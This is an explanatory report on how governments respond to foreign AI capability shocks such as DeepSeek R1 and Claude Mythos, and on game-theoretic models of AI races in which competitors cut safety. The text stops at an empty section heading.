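# How governments respond to AI capability shocks from abroad, and whether the response builds lasting safety institutions

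## What is an AI capability shock, and how can a government respond?

An AI capability shock is a sudden public demonstration that an AI system can do more than a government had assumed. Two recent shocks involved the United States and China, one originating in each country. The Chinese one came on 20 January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved math and science problems about as well as o1, then the best reasoning model sold by the American company OpenAI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives R1's price as $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day. President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of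 Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, 2025).

In April 2026 it was an American model that caused alarm abroad. Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, and shared it with a group of mostly American firms so that they could repair their software first. In London the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre held unscheduled meetings, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima's round-up of the reaction, *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos;* (2026). The Chinese government said nothing in public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called Mythos China's second wake-up call after ChatGPT, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary, includes the view that Anthropic's arrangement with its partners put China at a disadvantage.

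Governments do react to events like these, but it is much less clear whether their reactions create public bodies that keep examining a dangerous technology after the news coverage stops, or mainly speed up the race to build it. Some people favor a faster race because they think staying ahead of the rival is the best protection available. Others want binding oversight of every developer, including those in their own country.

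### What counts as a shock

The definition depends on what a government had assumed, because someone has usually predicted the event. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed American surprises from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite weapon and concluded that someone had foreseen the event in nearly every case. Officials lost the forecast among hundreds of others that looked equally plausible, or found the risk easier to ignore than to act on. The board called this a "capability surprise". A capability shock is narrower because it has to be public. An intelligence agency can learn of a secret breakthrough and change policy quietly, without share prices falling or reporters asking the president for a response.

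The assumptions that a shock upsets may be about cost or timing as much as raw ability. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* lists four types of technology surprise: a scientific breakthrough, the exposure of secret progress, progress that comes sooner than expected, and a new use for existing tools. R1 fits the third type best. It upset the belief that American firms had a decisive lead in part because only they could afford enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, as Yasir Atalan describes in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. A shock depends on what people believe at the time, and they can be partly wrong. The low costs that so alarmed investors were mostly DeepSeek's own figures, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about them.

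Many commentators compared R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States in October 1957. Atalan rejected the comparison because DeepSeek still relied on American hardware and because AI advances by many small steps. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts reserved the phrase for a case where China actually surpasses the United States. Both arguments concern who is ahead, but a government can be badly shocked even while its country is still in front.

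A shock is external when it comes from a developer outside the government's jurisdiction, especially one in a rival state, and domestic when the developer is at home. The same model can be both. Anthropic's Mythos was external in London and Beijing but domestic in Washington, where the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026). The distinction determines which developers a government can command. Washington required Anthropic to suspend access to a powerful model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but had no such power over DeepSeek. If a government tightens oversight in response to an external shock, the new rules apply to domestic firms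 that did not cause the alarm, and those firms can argue that the rules will help the rival.

A rival's capability can also cause a shock before it harms anyone. The National Academies volume separates four stages: someone develops the technology, an adversary decides on a hostile act, the adversary uses the technology, and the target finds out. A capability shock can happen at the first stage. Mythos could find flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, but attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model and said it could not be sure Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

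That low percentage is only a limited reason for calm. It was presumably low partly because exploiting a flaw used to take experts a lot of time, and Mythos could do that step by itself, perhaps within hours. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said that the Strait of Hormuz was a known danger, whereas here officials faced the unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that demonstrated capabilities should inform security and safety policy, while labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages.

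### The shocks and the vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which may let a developer that is behind gain some of a leading model's abilities without repeating the work that produced them. How well distillation works and how much it costs are still unsettled.

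An export control is a legal restriction on supplying particular goods or technology to foreign buyers. Governments have applied them to AI chips and, more recently, to AI models. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, warns that export controls have a far worse record with software and data than with physical goods.

| Date | Model and developer | What it demonstrated | Where it was external |
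|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, China), open-weight | Reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price | United States |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, United States), restricted access | Finding and exploiting software flaws without expert help | China, Britain and every other country outside the United States |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic), with Fable 5 as its public version | Strong hacking ability in a line of models that now had a public version, with added safeguards | As for Mythos Preview |
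| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China), released with a promise of open weights | Third place on a widely used index of model ability, close behind the American leaders | United States |

Kimi K3 differed from R1. Taboga describes it as a near-frontier model with a near-frontier price, and the heaviest losses he records after its release were at other Chinese AI companies. Zhipu AI's shares fell 35%, while Nvidia's fell less than 5%. Washington's concern was that a Chinese laboratory was so close to the frontier at all.

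### Five kinds of response

Governments have five broad ways of responding, and most real packages mix several.

- Acceleration speeds up the country's own development through money, procurement or lighter rules. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told US defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
- Denial tries to hold the rival back. In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to the H800, the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek trained its models. DeepSeek had bought its supply before then, as RUSI's commentary notes.
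- Hardening protects likely targets against the new capability. After the Mythos announcement, ministries in India met and gave orders to shore up the defences of the financial sector.
- Oversight examines or constrains the country's own developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to give the government 30 days with a new frontier model before they release it to other trusted partners.
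- Diplomacy seeks common rules or understandings with other governments, rivals included. Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made AI impossible for politicians to ignore, as Fortune (2024) put it.

The labels describe what a measure does, and some of these measures do little. The 30-day review is voluntary, so it examines developers without constraining them, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it would leave gaps if a major company declined to take part. The same order also directs agencies to secure government networks, which is hardening. It makes more sense to classify the parts of such an order separately than to classify it as a whole.

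The five kinds of response also differ in what they tend to leave behind. A government can harden its banks or tighten a chip rule through existing departments. Oversight is harder to sustain that way because it requires staff who know how to test each new model.

### What would make a safety institution last

A safety institution is a standing public body whose job is to find, assess or limit the dangers of a technology. Examples include UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists other steps that governments have taken, including mandatory incident reports, updated risk registers and encouragement for companies to write safety frameworks. These measures may matter a great deal, but each needs some institution to keep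 it going.

Durability means more than survival. Five questions test it:

- Does the body still exist? A new name is no proof that it has ended, and an old name is no proof that it still does the same work.
- Does it rest on statute? A president can undo a predecessor's executive order with a signature, whereas abolishing a body that Congress created by law normally takes another act of Congress.
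- Is it funded? Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse to pool information about AI-related software flaws, but it supplies no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, the lead agency, had not specifically requested any for the 2027 fiscal year.
- Is it independent of those who promote the technology? An agency that must both speed up an industry and find fault with its products has a reason to go easy on the second task.
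- Do decision-makers heed it?

The last question, whether officials heed the institution, is the hardest to answer from outside and arguably the most important. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, Roosevelt first had the problem studied at a cost of $6,000 a year, according to the Defense Science Board. Two years passed before he acted decisively. A safety institution can have a building, a budget and a legal charter and still see its warnings studied but not acted on. The best evidence that officials heed it is a decision they changed, delayed or dropped because of its findings.

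### Did the shock cause the response?

A reactive policy is a measure that a government adopts because of a shock. A measure that follows a shock may be unrelated to it, so three checks help to identify the reactive ones: whether the measure was already planned, whether it came after the shock, and whether the people who wrote it cited the shock as a reason.

None of these is decisive alone. Officials always work on several things at once, so a measure can follow an alarm by coincidence. Politicians also like to cite dramatic events in support of measures they already wanted. A measure is likely to be reactive if nobody had proposed it before the alarm, it came soon afterward, and officials justified it by pointing to the alarm. If a government expands or speeds up an existing plan, only that change counts as reactive.

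The fate of Executive Order 14110 shows how the checks work. President Biden signed the order, the main American one on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Most of it concerned standards and the government's own use of AI, but it also drew on Korean War-era national security powers to scrutinise high-risk commercial systems. Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month of the DeepSeek panic. David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, then claimed that DeepSeek had proved Trump right, because Biden's rules held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had in fact adopted extensive AI safety regulations. Neither the timing nor Sacks's claim is enough to show that DeepSeek caused the revocation.

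The timing rules out DeepSeek's R1 as the reason Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party included the repeal in the platform it released on 8 July 2024, six months before R1 came out. Trump signed the revocation on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's AI order in a single line, as item (ggg) of 78 revocations. Trump's stated reasons are diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and the burden of regulation, and he doesn't mention China or DeepSeek.

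R1 also appeared on 20 January, so the moment of alarm is a better starting point than the release date. Markets moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on R1's use and outside analyses had circulated, and Trump made his "wake-up call" remark on the 27th. Even his follow-up order of 23 January, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, came before the crash (Fortune, 2025).

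Trump gave the date of the revocation as 20 January when he notified the House of Representatives, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The administration filed it with the Office of the Federal Register at 8:45 on the morning of 27 January, and the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, printed it on the 28th. Dating the decision by its publication would wrongly place it a day after Nvidia's fall.

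So the revocation fails all three checks, and Sacks was justifying it after the fact. DeepSeek may still have made it harder for anyone to revive Biden's order, but showing that would require evidence from the months after the revocation.

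## Why do governments react to a rival's technical advance?

When a rival pulls ahead, a government may act out of fear or copy whatever seems to have worked for the rival, or one of its officials may use the news to promote an old plan. Scholars developed most theories of these reactions to explain weapons programmes or the politics of disasters. The theories broadly agree that governments are likely to speed up their own development of the technology. Few deal with oversight directly, so their predictions about it are partly inference.

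### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to guard its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. British ministers correctly saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked that Germans had reason to fear the British fleet.

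Leaders make the security dilemma worse when they assume that a rival knows their intentions are peaceful. They then take its countermeasures as proof of hostility and respond with more of their own, a pattern Jervis called the spiral model. In 1949, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. By that logic, any Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma gives the spiral a rational basis, since two states that want only security can still end up competing.

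Jervis analysed the choice of whether to arm using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best if it alone arms and worst if only its rival does. Both therefore arm, although both would prefer that neither did. They do so mainly because they fear the worst outcome, and people can disagree sharply about how bad it would be. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

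Jervis's argument partly supports the view that staying ahead is the best safety policy. A state that has time to respond need not match a rival's every step, so a country with a comfortable lead could use that time to examine its own developers. But Jervis adds that when a state makes itself safe by being stronger than everyone else, the others grow apprehensive and arm. The same lead therefore also gives the rival a reason to catch up.

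The security dilemma implies that after an external shock, governments will accelerate development, and officials will see one-sided limits on their own developers as choosing the worst outcome. Later models of technology races, in which competitors skimp on safety to save time, are built on the same fear. Oversight becomes more attractive if the rival accepts it too and each side can verify the other's compliance. In Jervis's view, inspection cannot guarantee anyone's future intentions, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble.

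The security dilemma also depends on technology. It eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive equipment looks different from offensive equipment, according to the abstract of Jervis's article. With Claude Mythos, defence and offence are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws for a bank to repair can find the same flaws for a thief. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such systems. It suggests, as one alternative, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

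### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began putting the spiral into mathematics while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He used two equations, one for each country. In the simplest case the countries are identical:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level changes. The number a measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The number m measures "fatigue", which is how much a country's own arms slow further building. The term g, which Richardson called "grievance", covers hostility that would exist even if the other side had no arms.

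Suppose a = 0.5, m = 1 and g = 10. The build-up stops (dx/dt = 0) when both sides reach g/(m − a) = 20. If a shock then raises g to 15, each country starts adding 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 15 = 5 units a year. The additions shrink as fatigue grows, and both countries settle at 30. Grievance rose by 5 but arms rose by 10, because each country also responded to the other's added arms.

A capability shock usually alarms one country more than the other. In the arms-race model, if only the first country's grievance rises to 15, its spending settles at about 26.7, and the other country's spending still rises from 20 to about 23.3. If each country's reaction to the other's spending (a) is stronger than the restraint from its own spending (m), spending grows without limit.

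The equations have no term for oversight, but one can treat it as extra fatigue. If grievance stays at 15 and oversight raises m from 1 to 1.25 in both countries, both return to 20, their level before the shock. If only one country adopts oversight, it settles at 22.5 and its rival at 26.25. The rival also slows down, since it has less to react to, but it ends up ahead. The lower total is an argument for binding oversight, though someone who wants to stay ahead can object to the gap. The example assumes that oversight slows development, but a few weeks of testing before release may hardly slow it.

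Richardson's equations include no budget limit and no leader who plans ahead. He said himself that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that three countries can form an unstable race even when every pair among them is stable. It is also unclear what x should measure for AI. Battleships can be counted, but x could now be chips, money or the ability of the best model, and these need not move together. The equations also leave out any lasting effect of a temporary scare. If grievance falls back to 10, both countries return to 20, but in practice a government may have created an agency that remains after the scare has passed.

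Arms race models have fit real data poorly. Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support, though he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. Spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are reacting to a third. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of spending records commonly proposed as arms races and found that in most of them the two countries' spending was independent. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are useful for checking an argument about escalation, but they are a weak basis for forecasting it.

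### Copying the rival

Unlike Richardson's model, which concerns how much a government builds, theories of emulation concern what it builds. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike, because those that ignore a rival's successful methods suffer for it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the book, states copy rivals' military practices even when these clash with their own ideology, as revolutionary governments have done.

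Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to copy a rival's new technology, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. States that lack either can respond in other ways. Horowitz's dissertation, in which he developed the theory, lists countering the innovation, forming alliances and shifting towards neutrality.

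*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier to show why a military's organisation matters. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a moving airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz thought AI might spread quickly if companies developed it for commercial uses, leaving little advantage to the first country to have it. The advantage would be larger if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. DeepSeek's R1 was evidence that AI spreads quickly.

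Governments copy what they think made a rival succeed, and they can be wrong about what that was. Sacks's case against Biden's rules, for example, was an argument for imitating China that rested on a mistake about Chinese regulation. On this theory, a government would copy a rival's safety institution only if officials came to believe that it contributed to the rival's success, or at least didn't hinder it. That condition seems hard to meet, but not impossible. If a country's careful testing made foreign customers trust its models, its competitors would have a reason to test as well.

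### Creative insecurity

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, supports his theory with more statistics. His 2016 book, *The Politics of Innovation*, argues that domestic institutions and policies do not determine how innovative a country is. In a feature excerpted by Georgia Tech, Taylor explains that new technology creates losers as well as winners, and the losers use politics to slow it down. A foreign threat makes it harder for them to do so, because the country needs its own weapons, or needs exports to pay for strategic imports. Taylor uses the term "creative insecurity" for the condition that favours innovation, in which people see more danger abroad than in their rivals at home.

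Taylor measures innovation mainly by patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cite. A set of slides, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others* (Taylor, 2018), compares national innovation rates from 1975 to 1995 with a scale of foreign conflict that runs from no military action, through threats and displays of force, to war. Greater threat was associated with more innovation, though no correlation exceeds 0.35. Taylor also rated some 30 economies on a five-point scale of the balance between domestic and external threats. Signs that external threats outweigh domestic ones include few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, and no recent civil war. He adds historical case studies of Israel, Taiwan, Ireland and Mexico, which an unsigned review of his book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), says he uses to check whether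 the idea is plausible, not to prove it.

*Innovation and Threats* (2020), a statistical study, also found that external threats increased innovation, and the result held across different periods and ways of running the analysis. The study counted a foreign state as a threat if its pattern of alliances differed enough from the country's own, and measured national power by combining population, economic strength and military strength. States in dangerous surroundings also tended to innovate at the frontier of defence technology. This method does not rely on a historian's judgement of how threatened a country was, but it also does not measure what leaders believed, which is central to Taylor's theory and which the study leaves to later research.

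Mark Robbins, a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto, criticised Taylor's theory in *Security and Insecurity* (2018), an issue of the student journal Queen's Policy Review. He argued that Taylor picked favourable cases. Turkey had serious external threats and internal cohesion for most of the period, yet innovated little, and Robbins also listed North Korea and Iran among the exceptions. North Korea is a questionable counterexample, because patent counts would not capture its missile programme. Robbins also doubted that a theory about insecurity fits the United States, given its geography and military. He was more worried that politicians might conclude that provoking conflicts abroad is good for the economy.

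The remaining evidence shows a moderate association between foreign threat and inventiveness over decades. It does not show that one alarming week in January makes a country more inventive. The unsigned review also raises the possibility that an immediate danger pulls resources into defence and away from research, so a shock like Mythos could lead to hardening before innovation. The implication for oversight is discouraging, because a foreign threat weakens safety regulators who want to delay a release as well as Taylor's losers, who are on the same side of the argument but are protecting an old position.

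### Who has a proposal ready

All these theories treat a government more or less as one person, but scholars of domestic politics look at the people inside it, many of whom had their own goals before the shock.

For his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington who worked on health and transport. He described three mostly separate "streams": the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have been refining, and politics, including elections and public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and somebody with a proposal can attach it to a problem while politicians are willing to act. Windows close quickly, seldom leaving time to design a new policy, so people with finished proposals have a large advantage. A shock therefore influences when a government acts, but its response depends largely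 on which proposals were already in circulation.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy tends to stay stable for years while a small circle of experts and interested parties controls it, then changes abruptly when outsiders start paying attention. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. Enthusiasm for a technology tends to create bodies that promote it, as happened with civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, while criticism brings in courts, legislators and regulators who were previously kept outside. A shock should therefore leave promoters in place if people take it to mean that their country is falling behind, and give overseers a chance to step in if people take it to mean that the technology is dangerous.

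In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". Such events are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes formed an organised community that could press Congress for preventive measures. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and debate after them was mostly about relief.

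A capability shock is an unusual focusing event because it rarely causes visible damage. The harm from an oil spill is obvious, but R1 could be taken to mean that American firms needed more chips, fewer rules or stricter export controls, so whoever first explained it convincingly had an advantage. Oversight should grow after a shock if its advocates have legal text ready, an agency that could do the work and a politician willing to sponsor it. If they have only a general concern, governments will probably adopt other people's plans.

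### Who declares the emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat. Someone with authority presents the issue as a danger to the survival of something people value, such as the state. The government can then use measures that normal politics would not allow, but only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Trump's "wake-up call" remark about DeepSeek would barely qualify as such a claim, since it concerned competition and not the nation's survival.

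Securitization, or treating an issue as a security threat, usually favours speeding up domestic development and denying technology to rivals, but it can also justify regulating companies at home. Biden's AI order, for example, used Korean War-era powers, the sort of exceptional measure the theory describes. Such measures let a government act fast, but oversight created without the legislature may have few defenders there when a new president wants to end it.

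Some people also benefit from alarm about a rival. Jervis thought cooperation was especially hard when a military-industrial complex wants arms for its own reasons. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who rejected the whole idea of action and reaction and thought that arms programmes follow the internal demands of national armaments policy. Where this is true, a rival's advance mainly gives people an argument for budgets they already wanted. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians exploited a "missile gap" that did not exist.

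Alarm about AI may benefit firms that want government contracts or lighter rules, defence agencies that want money, and safety institutes, whose work looks more necessary when a model is frightening. These interests do not show whether a particular alarm is justified. A company can profit from describing its model as dangerous and be right about the danger, so the motive is a reason to have someone independent check the claim.

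### Is being first the right thing to worry about?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments often react to the wrong thing. In an interview with The Wire China about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argued that political leaders in the AI race fixate on the wrong measures, and that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve almost every part of an economy. Their benefits take decades to arrive and go to countries that train enough ordinary engineers and get ordinary firms to adopt the technology. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States rose to economic leadership by spreading machine-based manufacturing across its industries.

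If Ding is right, a new model that tops a ranking for a few months is weak evidence of national power, and governments trying to speed up AI should fund workforce training and adoption before they fund the next record-breaking model. Oversight also looks like less of a disadvantage, because a month of testing before release hardly matters if the contest lasts thirty years.

There are two reasons to doubt that Ding's argument applies to every AI shock. First, AI models increasingly help to build their successors, whereas electricity did not help design new power stations, so an early lead in AI might grow instead of fading. Second, a model that can break into a bank endangers the bank immediately, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts the model. The argument is therefore more convincing as a response to the panic over R1 than to the alarm over Mythos.

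### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What should follow an external shock | When oversight should grow |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Acceleration, strongest where the developer's country is an adversary | When the rival accepts it too and each can check |
| Emulation | Measures modelled on the rival's | When officials think it helped the rival |
| Creative insecurity | Sustained investment in innovation, if foreign threats outweigh domestic tensions | Rarely, while the foreign threat dominates |
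| Agenda setting | Whatever proposals were ready | When its advocates have a draft and a sponsor |
| Threat construction | Exceptional powers, and money for those who raised the alarm | When the alarm is about the technology more than the rival |

Several of these explanations can be true of one government at once. More spending after a shock is consistent with nearly all of them, so telling them apart requires more specific evidence.

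Mythos offers an unusually good comparison because several governments faced the same model at the same time. If fear of a rival drives reactions, Beijing should have accelerated much more than London, which counts the United States as an ally. Jervis notes that Britain and France welcomed each other's rearmament after Hitler's rise. If the danger itself matters more, Beijing, London and Washington should all have hardened their banks and networks. Beijing was publicly silent, and a large Chinese response without public alarm would be hard to explain by securitization unless the audience that had to accept the threat was entirely inside the party and the state.

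If a measure's text closely matches an old bill or agency request, that supports the agenda-setting account. A measure suggests emulation if it resembles something the rival had already done and nobody in the country had proposed it.

Cases where the alarm was exaggerated also help test these explanations. In Richardson's equations, spending falls once grievance does. If officials learn that the rival was weaker than they feared but the money and powers stay in place, the influence of people who benefit from them becomes a likelier explanation. Creative insecurity is harder to test on AI because its evidence spans decades, and R1 came out less than two years ago.

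Kimi K3 was a second piece of bad news for Washington about Chinese AI, eighteen months after R1. If fear drives governments' reactions, the second reaction should be about as strong as the first, or stronger. Kingdon's theory allows for a much weaker one if officials were busy with something else or if the people with policy proposals had already used them.

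## Does a race lead the competitors to cut safety?

A competitor that skips tests may finish sooner, and rivals who expect this have a reason to skip tests too. Richardson's arms race equations can't show this, because they track only how much each side builds. Game theorists have therefore written models in which each competitor also chooses how careful to be. In most of these models, competitors give up some safety, but how much depends heavily on the size of the lead and on how much each side minds losing.

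### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

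Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Just under that level it would succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success. The trailing team therefore undercuts when

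s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's best safety level is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With more safety it would lose the race, and with less it would add danger without improving its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a one-sentence explanation instead of the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. A team with no rivals would always choose complete safety, so all the danger in these examples comes from competition.

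In the formula, a capability shock lowers a government's estimate of its lead, Δ. If enmity is 0.5, a government that believed its lead was 0.5 and learns that it is only 0.2 would cut safety from 1 to 0.4, even if the rival had been that close for a year.

### More rivals and more information

To work out the danger before anyone knows who is ahead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

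| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agrees with the main result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that "fragmentation" shifts an industry's resources toward speed.

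Disaster is least likely when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a close rival behind it drops its precautions. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

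Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. In their model, a state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 73% chance of winning when m = 5 and is nearly certain to win when m = 50. As m grows without limit, their result for the leader becomes s = Δ/e, which confirms the derivation above.

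When luck matters a lot, states gain little by sacrificing safety, so they mostly don't. Public information is then safer than private information, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Public information becomes more dangerous only in decisive races, where luck matters little (above about m = 6 in the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot). They expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Most frontier models fit that description fairly well, which is a reason to worry about shocks that reveal a close race.

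### When competitors can wait and respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once and cannot react. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can deploy its most powerful version of the technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In this model, a larger lead can make the race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a decent chance of winning with what it has, it gambles on immature technology, and catching up reduces the shared danger. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. Risk is often lowest when the trailing state is so far behind that cutting corners would be pointless.

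Safety research can also make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, but the trailing state holds back if the risk is just above 17%. A modest safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore stops the trailing state from holding back, which raises the chance of an eventual disaster. Larger improvements do help, and so do improvements to technology that states would deploy anyway. Both results describe the safest equilibrium available, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

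*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. If each firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows the other will follow. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

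The second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady pace. Firms race when the danger is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest AI models for a while. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, describing conditions in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second.

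Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how strong a rival is, which can start a scramble. These models consider information about whether a rival has slowed down, which makes it possible to slow down in return. A testing body that publishes how close two countries are in capability might therefore add to the danger, while one that could confirm a pause would reduce it.

### When regulation helps

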